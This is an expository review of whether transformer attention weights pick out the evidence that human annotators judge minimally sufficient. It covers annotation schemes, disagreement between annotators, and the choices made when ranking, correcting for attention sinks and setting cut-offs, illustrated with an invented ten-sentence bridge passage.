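# Whether model attention identifies the evidence humans judge causally sufficient in text

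## Attention weights, human evidence and the two meanings of sufficiency

A language model that answers a question about a text processes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each token, the model computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much information it takes from each of the other tokens. Researchers can record these weights and use them to rank the sentences of the text. Human annotators, given the same text, question and answer, can mark the few sentences that justify the answer.

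Overlap between the two selections does not show that the model got its answer from the same sentences as the person. The annotator's marks record what justifies an answer, but what causes a model to produce that answer can differ from one model to the next. Attention weights are convenient because the model computes them as it produces the answer, but finding out what the answer depends on requires running the model again on altered text.

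### An example passage

Take a passage of ten sentences about an invented bridge:

1. The Varda Bridge carries a road and a footpath over the river Varda.
2. It opened in 1974, after six years of work.
3. Elena Marsh designed the bridge.
4. A local yard supplied the steel.
5. Tomas Reiter, the engineer who supervised the building work, was born in Austria.
6. A flood in 1971 destroyed one of the two piers.
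7. Marsh was born in Portugal and trained as an engineer there.
8. The town repainted the bridge in 1998.
9. About nine thousand vehicles cross it each day.
10. A small museum on the east bank shows the original drawings.

The question is "In which country was the designer of the bridge born?" Answering it takes two steps, from the bridge to Marsh and from Marsh to Portugal, so researchers call it a multi-hop question. Sentence 5 is a distractor because it gives the birthplace of a different engineer.

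### How a model computes attention weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most language models still use in some variant. The model holds a vector, a list of numbers, at every token position. An attention head multiplies each of these vectors by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that the head gives to position s when it updates position t is

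α(t, s) = exp(q(t) · k(s) / √d) / Σ exp(q(t) · k(r) / √d)

where q(t) is the query at t, k(s) is the key at s, d is the length of these two vectors, and the sum runs over every position r that the head may read from. The dot product q(t) · k(s) is a matching score. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would make training difficult. The remaining operation, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and the result feeds into the vector at position t.

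In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Encoder models such as BERT, which are common in work on text classification, do not have this restriction.

All this describes one head at one position. Vaswani and colleagues' encoder had 48 heads, 8 in each of its 6 layers. Qwen3-32B, an open model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), has 64 layers of 64 heads, which produce 4,096 distributions at every position, or more than 800,000 over a text of 200 tokens. Some newer models have fewer heads that can attend to the whole text. In *Jevidence*, a study of evidence retrieval with attention, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) counted only the layers in which a token can attend to every earlier token, and found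 320 heads in Gemma-4-31B-it and 384 in Qwen3.6-27B. In Gemma's other layers, a token can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, and Qwen's other layers use linear attention, which yields no weights of this kind.

So any single number for "the model's attention to sentence 7" depends on the researcher's choices. The researcher chooses the unit of text to rank, which may be a token, a sentence or a table row, and a readout position, the token whose attention to the text counts. This is often the last token before the answer. The researcher must then combine the weights on all of a unit's tokens into one score, across heads that may do quite different jobs. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that individual heads learned different tasks, some apparently tied to sentence structure.

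The formula also gives two reasons for caution in interpreting a large weight. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token has useful information, and in many models the surplus goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention whatever its content. Each weight also only multiplies a value vector, so a large weight contributes little if that vector is close to zero.

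Mixing between layers causes more trouble for the comparison with human evidence. After the first layer, the vector at a token in sentence 7 also contains information from earlier positions. A model could connect "Marsh" in sentence 7 with "designed the bridge" in sentence 3 at an early layer and store the result at sentence 7. The last token before the answer would then need to attend only to sentence 7, although the answer depended on both sentences. *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) found this pattern in small transformers trained to follow chains of stored records. The models resolved the intermediate steps in earlier layers and at earlier positions, and how much of the chain the answer position attended to varied between training runs.

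### What an annotator marks

Annotated evidence, also called a human rationale, is the set of units that annotators marked as supporting the answer. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets with such marks, on tasks from film reviews to clinical trials. By their definition, a rationale should be sufficient for making the prediction but need not be comprehensive, meaning it can omit some of the text that supports the answer.

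The annotated evidence for the bridge question, {3, 7}, is also minimal sufficient evidence, because the two sentences together are enough for the answer and neither is enough alone. A passage can contain more than one such set. If sentence 10 said that the museum also honours Marsh's birth in Portugal, {3, 10} would be a second minimal set. The larger set {3, 7, 10} would then be sufficient and comprehensive, but not minimal.

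A judgement of this kind concerns only the question and the text, not a model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit by defining a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Under this definition, a reader may not guess at missing links. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The text would be sufficient if it also said that Alice is his mother and that all her children were born in New York. By the same standard, sentence 7 alone does not answer the bridge question, because a reader who sees only that sentence cannot know that Marsh designed anything.

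In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) describe the contrast as one between evidence and explanation. Evidence is a property of the task and lets a user check a prediction quickly. An explanation concerns the reasons behind one model's prediction, and there is no human-made answer key for it. In their example, the review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", a classifier may rely on the word "horror" because horror films tend to get lower ratings, but no expert would mark that word as evidence that the review is negative.

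### Sufficient for a reader, sufficient for the model

A set of units is sufficient for a reader if a person shown only these units can justify the answer. It is sufficient for the model if the model keeps its answer when only these units and the question remain visible. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on sufficiency for the model. It defines the best rationale for a predicted word as the smallest subset of the preceding tokens from which the model would predict the same word, whether or not a person would find that subset convincing.

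Text can be sufficient in one sense but not the other, even for a very simple model. For example, a model might output the designer's country of birth if the visible text names the designer and gives their birthplace, and otherwise output the first country in the text.

| Visible sentences | Can a reader justify "Portugal"? | Output of the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Yes | Portugal |
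| 3 and 7 | Yes | Portugal |
| 7 | No | Portugal |
| 5 and 7 | No | Austria |
| All except 3 | No | Austria |
| All except 7 | No | Austria |

The annotated evidence {3, 7} is sufficient for both the reader and the model, but it is minimal only for the reader, because sentence 7 alone is sufficient for the model. Adding text can also make sufficient evidence insufficient for the model, as happens when sentence 5 is added to {7}.

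A unit is necessary for the model if removing it changes the model's answer. In the full passage, sentence 3 is necessary for the imagined model because it rules out Austria, which only sentence 5 raises as a possible answer. When sentence 7 stands alone, sentence 5 is gone, so the model doesn't need sentence 3. The definition fails when a text repeats itself. If two sentences gave Marsh's birthplace, hiding either one alone would change nothing, so neither would count as necessary, although the model needs one of them.

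Real models take similar shortcuts. Allchin reports that when the rest of a chain of records is hidden, the model often copies the only remaining value, so a set sufficient for the model can be smaller than the evidence the task requires. Models can also answer from memory. If the passage had been about a famous bridge, a model might have named the right country without the passage, and the empty set would have been sufficient for that model.

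Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, meaning that it would not satisfy a careful reader. Another model had classified the contexts as sufficient or insufficient, with 93% accuracy on 115 hand-labelled cases, so mislabelling may explain some of these successes, though hardly most of them. Memory does not fully explain them either, because correct answers on insufficient context remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer with no context.

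The same text can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, accept this and treat sufficiency as a matter of degree, measured by how often a given model answers correctly from a given set of evidence. Even the evidence humans choose may not always be enough for a model. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested whether it is, using models ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Researchers use human rationales as the gold standard for machine-made ones, but the paper pointed out that a rationale resembling them may not be sufficient for the model.

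Finding out what a model depends on requires an intervention, because even careful annotation cannot show it. Researchers change the text available to the model, run it again and compare the answers. A common intervention is masking, which hides units from the model during its computation. Allchin's version adds a large negative number to the hidden tokens' matching scores at every layer, which reduces their attention weights to practically zero while all other tokens keep their positions. However, a model may behave oddly when parts of a text are missing, so a changed answer may partly reflect the strangeness of the input. For example, when Vafa and colleagues gave the older model GPT-2 only the word "the", placed somewhere other than at the start of a sequence, its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

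The difference between the reader's evidence and the model's is clearest when the model answers incorrectly. If a model answers "Austria" to the bridge question, {3, 7} is still the correct evidence for the correct answer, but the text that led to the model's answer almost certainly includes sentence 5. Studies differ on which answer they test against. Vafa and colleagues use the model's output, while Allchin uses the correct answer to test sufficiency and the model's answer to test necessity.

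### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that research on explanations repeatedly confused plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. For a ranking of sentences, this means that the output depended on the sentences ranked highest. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the confusion was dangerous because a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, for example, may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with none.

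They also argued that an explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful, using a hypothetical system as an example. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they can trust the model when the highlights look sensible. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

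Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality or human-made answer keys. On this view, overlap with annotated evidence measures only plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues agree that such overlap does not establish that the model relied on the marked text. This seems right as a rule for interpreting overlap scores, though knowledge of the task can still narrow down what a model used. For example, the Varda Bridge does not exist, so no model can have learned Marsh's birthplace in training. A model that answered many such questions correctly, with distractors in place, would have to be using sentences like 7. But that inference rests on the design of the passages and the model's accuracy, so it would hold whatever the attention weights were.

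Faithfulness has proved hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that a determined critic could find a counterexample to any method, and called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still makes the same distinction between the two qualities. It notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

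*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between two kinds of source text. A corroborative source supports the output, for instance because the output follows logically from it, and would still support the same output if a different model had produced it. A contributive source influenced the model. The paper defines influence mainly for training documents, by asking how the output would differ had the model trained without the document, but extends the idea to text in the prompt by asking what the model would have produced without the passage. Sentence 3 supports the answer "Portugal" whatever the model does with it, but whether it influenced the answer depends on the model.

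The kind of text that matters depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to check an answer needs text that supports it. Cheng and colleagues state that their retrieval method is meant to find supporting text, so human annotations are a fair test of it. An engineer trying to find out why a model said "Austria" needs the text that influenced that answer.

A study that ranks sentences by attention and compares them with human annotations therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether the sentences with the highest attention weights match the annotated evidence, and the second is whether the model's answer depends on those highly weighted sentences.

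## How annotators mark minimal sufficient evidence

Whether attention matches the annotated evidence depends partly on what researchers asked the annotators to mark. Some ask for enough text to justify the answer and others for all the text that supports it, so the annotated evidence for the same passage differs. Proving that a set of sentences is minimal and sufficient would take several readers who have not seen the rest of the text, so researchers mostly use methods that require less work. In such a test, one reader would get the whole set, and each of the others would get it with a different sentence missing. For the bridge question, one reader would get sentences 3 and 7, another only sentence 3, and a third only sentence 7.

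### Revealing words until a reader guesses the answer

Vafa and colleagues tested sufficiency on human readers, using narrative passages from the Lambada collection, where people need both the nearby and the more distant text to predict the last word reliably. One volunteer, the selector, read a whole passage and ranked 15 of its words by how much they would help someone guess the last one. A second volunteer, the predictor, saw these words added one at a time, with gaps showing how far apart they were in the passage, and guessed after each. One sample screen shows "phone", "reception", "able", "get" and "a". Predictors were never told whether a guess was right, because knowing that a guess was wrong would have been a clue. The words on the screen at the first correct guess became the human rationale.

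The 107 rationales contain 6.0 words on average. A second pair of volunteers repeated the exercise for 15% of the passages. The two sets of results had a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is good evidence of sufficiency, since a person produced the answer from these words. The evidence of minimality is weaker because nobody then removed words to check whether the rest was enough. Suppose a selector ranked the sentences of the bridge passage in the order 7, 5, 3. If a predictor could justify "Portugal" only after seeing all three, the rationale would include sentence 5 even though it is unnecessary. The procedure finds the shortest sufficient beginning of the selector's list, and a better ranking might have given a shorter rationale. Selectors also had to rank the word just before the missing one first, whether or not it helped.

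### Rating sufficiency and compactness

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, used ratings instead of a guessing test. Each item is a short English or Chinese text with a word or phrase hidden, and annotators highlight the tokens that support the hidden answer. A rationale must be sufficient for a reader and also compact, so that removing any token would change the prediction or make it difficult. This comes close to minimal sufficient evidence, though a token may stay even if it only makes the prediction easier.

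Ordinary annotators marked the tokens, and senior annotators scored each rationale from 1 to 3 for sufficiency and from 1 to 4 for compactness. A rationale needed an average sufficiency score of 3 to pass, so every rater had to be certain it was enough. It also needed an average compactness score of at least 3.6, so at least 60% of raters had to give it the top score. Rationales that failed went back for correction. After three rounds, the researchers discarded any that still failed, so the benchmark probably over-represents items whose evidence is easy to agree on.

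Some of these rationales are sufficient only with outside knowledge. One item reads "The country [MASK] is located directly to the east of Belgium", and a reader can't infer "Germany" from any of its words without knowing the geography. Joren and colleagues would call that context insufficient. The instructions also mixed two kinds of evidence, since ordinary annotators chose tokens by "their intuition on the model decision mechanism", while senior annotators judged the same tokens by what people need.

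The rationales are compact but can still be long. They cover about 30% of the text in the English grammar items and 60% in the arithmetic items, where most of the numbers and units matter. Even a random selection of tokens would overlap heavily with the arithmetic rationales.

Annotators can also apply a removal test themselves. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) told people answering common-sense questions to mark each word whose removal would lower their confidence in their answer. This wording encourages short rationales, but like the definition of necessity, it fails when the text repeats evidence. If two sentences both gave Marsh's birthplace, an annotator who followed the instruction literally would mark neither.

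### Texts with more than one sufficient set

An answer key with a single list of evidence sentences can misgrade a model when the passage repeats a fact. In the version of the bridge passage where sentence 10 also mentions Marsh's birth in Portugal, both {3, 7} and {3, 10} are minimal and sufficient. If an annotator correctly marks {3, 7} and a model's attention ranks sentences 3 and 10 highest, sentence 10 counts as an error, even though the model's pair justifies the answer equally well. Listing all three sentences as the evidence doesn't solve the problem, because either sufficient pair would then look incomplete.

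FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues released in 2018, stores alternative evidence sets separately. The sentences in one set together support or refute the claim, and a system gets credit for finding every sentence of at least one set, which is full coverage in its strict sense. A valid set that no annotator recorded still counts as a mistake, so the method depends on how thoroughly annotators searched for alternatives.

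HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of multi-hop questions, has one set of supporting sentences per question. Crowd workers read paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. The marked sentences therefore reflect the reasoning that the question's writer had in mind. If the paragraphs also support the answer in another way, the dataset doesn't record it.

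The same issue arises with scanned pages and other documents where the evidence is a region of the page. *DocAttriBench* (2026) had three annotators mark the boxes that contain the evidence for a sample of its questions, and kept all the valid boxes when there were several.

### Sufficient and complete marking in medical records

Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) collected both sufficient and complete evidence in *MDACE* from professional medical coders, who read patients' records and assign the standard diagnosis and procedure codes used for billing. The records in the study came from the critical care units of a Boston hospital.

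A coder normally looks for enough evidence to support a code and, to save time, ignores equally good evidence found later. The researchers let a team of two coders who specialised in hospital billing work this way, and asked another team of two, who specialised in billing for doctors' services, to mark complete evidence.

| | Hospital coders (sufficient evidence) | Fee coders (complete evidence) |
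|---|---|---|
| Patient charts | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence spans | 3,936 | 5,563 |
| Spans per chart | 13 | 107 |
| Codes per chart | 11 | 31 |
| Spans per assigned code | 1.2 | 3.4 |

A span is a stretch of marked text, about two tokens long on average. The effect of the instructions is clearest in the last row, where the hospital coders usually marked one mention for each code and the fee coders marked more than three. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the fee coders worked on different billing codes and marked text in about 11 documents per chart, compared with 2 for the hospital coders.

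Sufficient marking in MDACE does not guarantee minimal evidence. The guidelines encouraged coders to mark several pieces of evidence for a code if this didn't slow them down too much. Some marks are also insufficient. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues found "effusions" highlighted where the correct evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions", and their annotation tool could not link separate phrases into one piece of evidence. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) found "in the distant past" marked as evidence that a patient used to smoke.

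If one team marks sufficient evidence and another marks all the evidence, the first team's marks should fall within the second's. Beckh and colleagues tested this on the 118 notes, out of 470, that both teams had coded. The teams shared 331 codes in those notes, and the sufficient evidence was a subset of the complete evidence for only 55 of them, about one in six.

The two teams followed different coding rules, which Cheng, Jafari and colleagues had already given as a reason why their codes might differ. This explains why many codes appear in only one team's work. It is a weaker explanation for the other 276 shared codes, where the teams agreed on the code and marked different text. Several things could have contributed:

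- The complete evidence may have gaps. The dataset's creators concede that the fee coders might have marked only most of the evidence in patients' charts with many notes.
- The coders may have drawn different boundaries. If one marked "pleural effusions" and the other "effusions", an exact comparison would find that the longer span is not inside the shorter one.
- Beckh and colleagues counted "strict" subsets. In the mathematical sense of the word, this excludes cases in which both teams marked exactly the same text, and such cases should be common when a note mentions a condition only once.

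The result shows that the complete marks can't serve as a list of everything a hospital coder might have chosen. Without a breakdown of the 276 codes, we can't conclude that the teams disagreed about the evidence in five cases out of six.

Coders on the same team also differed. Before the main work, the two coders on each team independently marked the same three charts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53 for the hospital coders and 0.24 for the fee coders. Often they had marked the same or similar evidence in different places. For example, one coder supported a code with "asystole" in the discharge summary and the other with "cardiac arrest" in a doctor's note, and both were correct. Other differences came from optional codes and from one fee coder's inexperience. Agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96 after the coders discussed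 their differences and a supervisor decided any that remained. The coders could therefore settle on a common answer, but agreement between two new coders working alone might well be closer to the initial scores.

When attention is compared with human annotations, the annotator's choice between equally good mentions can greatly affect the score. Suppose a note contains the word "hypertension" four times and the coder marked only the first. A model that attends to only the third mention scores zero, and a model that attends to all four has three of its four choices counted as wrong. Beckh and colleagues examined the evidence that models selected and found that such repeats are common.

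Beckh and colleagues found that sufficient evidence did not appear earlier in the notes than complete evidence, although they had expected it to because people usually read from top to bottom. Researchers therefore can't assume that coders always mark the first mention and correct for that habit. The coders could search for a phrase and jump to it, which may partly explain the result. Because the analysis pooled all codes, coders could still have preferred the first mention of a particular condition.

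Cheng, Jafari and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a second scoring method, which accepts matching text from anywhere in the document. How well this works depends on the medical condition. The dataset's 133 evidence spans for the high blood pressure code use only 8 different wordings, so most repeats would match. The 20 spans for a history of nicotine dependence use 19 wordings, and a model that selects "former smoker" gets no credit if the coder marked "smoking history". Matching text without its context also counts some wrong selections as correct, such as "hr" meaning "hour" when the coder had marked "hr" meaning "heart rate".

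### Disagreement between annotators

Agreement is moderate in other recent datasets too, and people who agree on a label may still mark different words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha for two collections of social media posts. In HateXplain, whose annotators classified English posts as hateful, offensive or normal, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales. In HateBRXplain, where two experts judged Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, it was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales. In the Portuguese part of *MFTCXplain* (2025), the text that two annotators both marked made up between 55% and 63% of all the text that either had marked.

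*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports higher agreement figures for two other datasets, 0.84 for film reviews and 0.64 for judgements of grammar. These come from two people who checked rationales written by a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Starting from the same draft makes agreement easier, so the figures are weaker evidence that people would choose the same words unprompted. For the test set in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, replaced human annotators and marked the tokens necessary for the answer in 2,000 paragraphs. A match with those marks would show that one model's attention agrees with other models' judgement.

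Annotators may disagree at first because a text has several good evidence sets. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators classified toxic comments and then reviewed their differing answers. They had initially chosen identical answers for 34 to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected errors and also counted answers that the annotators accepted as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% for every question. These annotators were choosing categories rather than pieces of evidence, but the MDACE coders also accepted each other's choices after review.

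The words annotators mark can also vary with age and ethnicity. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited six groups of annotators, one for each combination of two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black/African American, Latino/Hispanic and White/Caucasian). Each annotator chose an answer and marked the words that supported it. The researchers compared the marked words only where all six groups had given the same answer, so disagreement about the answer can't explain the differences. Overlap between pairs of groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 to 0.67 for customer reviews, 0.52 to 0.64 for film reviews and 0.41 to 0.52 for common-sense questions. On the two review datasets, younger Black annotators tended to overlap least with the other groups.

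Jakobsen and colleagues call this systematic disagreement between groups. But only one person from each group marked each item, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to age or ethnicity. Two members of the same group might have differed nearly as much. The low overlap on common-sense questions may also come partly from the instructions, because annotators applied the removal test only to those questions, while in reviews they marked all the words they saw as evidence. Still, the evidence marked by a narrow group of annotators may not represent what other readers would mark. Jakobsen and colleagues found that models' rationales also matched some groups better than others.

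Researchers usually merge several annotators' marks into one answer key, which may then no longer be minimal or sufficient. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, made two versions of HateXplain, one with every token that any annotator had marked (the union) and one with only the tokens that all of them had marked (the intersection). *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it, which gives the union when there are only two of them.

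If three different sentences in the bridge passage gave Marsh's birthplace, three annotators could each mark sentence 3 together with a different one of them, and all three rationales would be minimal and sufficient. The intersection and the majority rule would both leave only sentence 3, which does not answer the question on its own. The union would contain four sentences, twice as many as a reader needs. Muscato and colleagues also used soft rationales, which give each token a score based on how the annotators marked it. These scores preserve the disagreement but don't show which sentences belong together.

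### What a comparison with each kind of evidence can claim

With sufficient marking, a match is more informative than a miss. If attention falls on the span a coder marked, it has found text that a professional would cite. If it falls elsewhere, that text may be irrelevant or another good mention, and the score does not distinguish the two. With complete marking, a miss is more informative because text outside the marks is more likely to be irrelevant, but a model that covers only a third of the marks may already have everything a reader needs.

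| Design | What a match supports | What else a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing test, Vafa and colleagues | Attention favours words from which one reader guessed the answer | Other words would have led to the same guess |
| Ratings, Shen and colleagues | Attention favours words that raters thought sufficient and needed | A different compact set exists |
| Alternative sets, FEVER | The selected sentences contain a full justification | The annotators missed a valid set |
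| One set, HotpotQA | Attention favours the sentences the question writer marked | The text offers another route to the answer |
| Sufficient marking, MDACE | Attention favours text that a coder would cite | The model selected an equally good mention |
| Complete marking, MDACE | Attention favours text that supports the code | The coders overlooked evidence, or the model selected only as much as a reader needs |

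## Ranking, cut-off and coverage: how the comparison is computed

To compare attention with human-annotated evidence, a researcher ranks the units of a text by attention, keeps the highest-ranked ones and measures how much they overlap with the evidence. Each step can reasonably be done in several ways, and switching between them can turn a miss into a hit even when the model and annotations stay the same.

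Suppose a model has read the bridge passage and its attention, combined into one score per sentence, divides up like this (with invented numbers):

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | .30 | .05 | .22 | .04 | .12 | .03 | .08 | .06 | .04 | .06 |

The evidence is still {3, 7}. The ranking, from highest to lowest, is 1, 3, 5, 7, then 8 and 10 (tied), 2, 4 and 9 (tied), and 6. Sentence 1 ranks first although it doesn't help answer the question, and the distractor, sentence 5, ranks above sentence 7.

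### From attention weights to a ranking

The researcher must first divide the text into units. Cheng and colleagues did this with fixed rules that ignore the question and the annotations, so every method they tested ranked the same sentences, table rows and headings. The rules were imperfect, and in one contract they made the clause number "2.2." its own unit. When a document had more than 64 units, as happened for 21% of the questions, Cheng and colleagues merged the shortest neighbouring units until 64 remained. Coarser units make hits easier, so scores from studies with different units are hard to compare.

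Annotators' marks often start or stop in the middle of a unit, so the comparison also needs a rule for what counts as a match. Cheng and colleagues count a unit as evidence if its overlap with an annotated span covers at least half of the shorter of the two. DeYoung and colleagues require an intersection over union (IOU) of more than 0.5, where IOU is the number of tokens two spans share divided by the number that appear in either. If an annotator marks 2 tokens in a 20-token sentence and the model selects the whole sentence, the selection is a match under the first rule but not under the second, because the IOU is only 2/20, or 0.1.

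The choice of readout position can change the results substantially. Cheng and colleagues' models give their decision at the last token of the prompt, which is a formatting marker. When the researchers averaged attention over this token and the three before it, the share of questions with an evidence unit ranked first rose from 15.6% to 76.4% for one model and fell from 64.9% to 45.3% for another. For models that write longer answers, researchers can average over all the generated tokens, as Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *LongCrafter*, a study of training data for long texts. Allchin found that averaging over every position in the input did no better than random selection, because most attention stays between neighbouring tokens.

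Next come the heads. Suppose one head out of four gives half of its attention to sentence 7 and the other three give it 2% each, while all four give 20% to sentence 5. The average over heads puts sentence 5 ahead, by 0.20 to 0.14, and the maximum puts sentence 7 ahead, by 0.50 to 0.20. Taking the maximum therefore preserves the signal of a specialised head, but it does the same for a head that stares at one place for no useful reason. (Summing over heads gives the same ranking as averaging.)

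Summing over layers raises a similar problem, because a layer with 95% of its attention on the instructions or on a sink contributes little to the total. SelfElicit, one of the methods Cheng and colleagues tested, therefore divides each layer's scores by that layer's total attention to the document, and averages over only the deeper half of the layers.

Researchers can also learn how much each head should count. The score of unit j is then

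s(j) = Σ θ(h) · a(j, h)

where a(j, h) is the attention that head h gives to the unit and θ(h) is the learned weight of that head. Cheng and colleagues' own method works like this, with separate weights for the last token and for the average over the tokens before it. They fitted the weights so that the scores would predict how far the model's confidence in its answer drops when a unit is deleted. This gives better rankings, but a match with human evidence then owes something to the deletion experiments as well as to attention.

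Because units also differ in length, adding up the attention on a unit's tokens favours long units, and dividing the sum by the number of tokens favours short ones. Suppose each word of the bridge passage is one token. After dividing, sentence 3, which is one half of the evidence, gets 0.044 per token and moves into first place, ahead of the much longer sentence 1. But sentence 7, the other half, has 11 words and gets only 0.007 per token, so it drops from fourth place to fifth, behind sentence 8. Using the highest weight on any single token avoids both biases, but a stray punctuation mark can then decide a unit's rank.

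### Correcting for attention sinks

In the example, sentence 1 may rank first only because it contains the first token. Allchin found this pattern in two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, where the first record in the text got the most attention in all 2,000 training examples. This held whether Allchin summed the weights, averaged them or took their maximum, so the record's length was not the cause.

One remedy is to drop the first unit and rescale the rest. Without sentence 1, the remaining shares add up to 0.70, and dividing by this total gives sentence 3 a share of 0.31, sentence 5 a share of 0.17 and sentence 7 a share of 0.11. Sentence 3 now ranks first. The correction removes no evidence from the bridge passage, but it would have removed half of the evidence if the opening sentence had named the designer. In Allchin's tests with 16 records, the answer was in the first record in about one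 in 16 examples, and excluding that record lowered an otherwise accurate selector's score by about three percentage points.

A second remedy is to start the text with an extra sentence that doesn't count as a unit, so that it absorbs the surplus attention. With one such sentence, the first record ranked highest in 36% of Allchin's examples for the smaller model, down from 100%. Every record can still be selected, but the model reads a different text. The added sentences also changed how accurately the Qwen models answered questions about conflicting facts.

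Sinks can also occur in the middle of a text. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) studied a model that assigns billing codes to the hospital records in MDACE. Its attention often went to tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. These made up 32.2% of all tokens but 5.8% of those in the annotated evidence. Setting their scores to zero brought attention closer to the annotations.

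However, Edin and colleagues suspected that the model stores information about the surrounding text at these tokens and retrieves it later. If so, attention on a comma helps produce the output, and setting it to zero makes the ranking more plausible but hides part of how the model reached that output. Dropping the first unit is less risky in models that process text from left to right, because the first token can't hold a summary of earlier text. But the later tokens of that unit do contain information.

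### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest cut-off keeps the top k units, with k fixed. In the original ranking, this selects {1, 3} at k = 2 and {1, 3, 5, 7} at k = 4. A fixed k suits datasets in which every question has the same amount of evidence, but few datasets are like this. In the seven datasets that Cheng and colleagues used, the average number of evidence units per question ranges from 1.8 to 3.7. If a question has eight evidence units, even a perfect ranking has a recall of 5/8 at k = 5.

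Researchers can instead set k to the average length of the annotated evidence in a dataset, or keep a fixed proportion of each text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, used 20% of the tokens as the standard length for three datasets and 10% for a fourth. An average is too short for some texts and too long for others. A neutral sentence in a restaurant review may contain no evidence of an opinion, but keeping a fixed proportion still selects some of its words.

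Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, measured how much selecting a fixed proportion of words can lower agreement with human annotations. They ranked the words of restaurant and laptop reviews, using two methods other than attention, and compared the top-ranked words with those that annotators had marked as expressing the opinion. They measured agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the selection that is evidence) and recall (the share of the evidence that is in the selection). When they kept the same proportion of every sentence, agreement was highest at one half, where it reached about 60%. It rose above 80% when an oracle, a rule with access to the annotations, chose how many words to keep in each sentence. No real method has that access, but the rankings were the same in both cases,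 so about 20 points of the apparent disagreement came from the cut-off.

Wagner and Foster also noticed that a cut-off based on the average length of the marked expressions would have kept less than half. The same pattern appears in the bridge example. Its evidence is two sentences long, but F1 rises from 0.50 at k = 2 to 0.67 at k = 4, because sentence 7 is ranked fourth. When a ranking is imperfect, the cut-off with the best F1 is often longer than the evidence.

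A threshold keeps every unit that scores above a certain value, so the size of the selection can vary. Edin and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on 60 annotated validation records and applied it to 61 test records. Choosing a threshold this way requires annotations. A fixed threshold also works less well when texts vary in length, because a longer text spreads the same total attention over more units, and a long enough text might have no units above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.07, the bridge selection is {1, 3, 5, 7}. If another ten sentences took half of the attention, sentence 7 would fall to 0.04 and the selection would shrink to {1, 3}.

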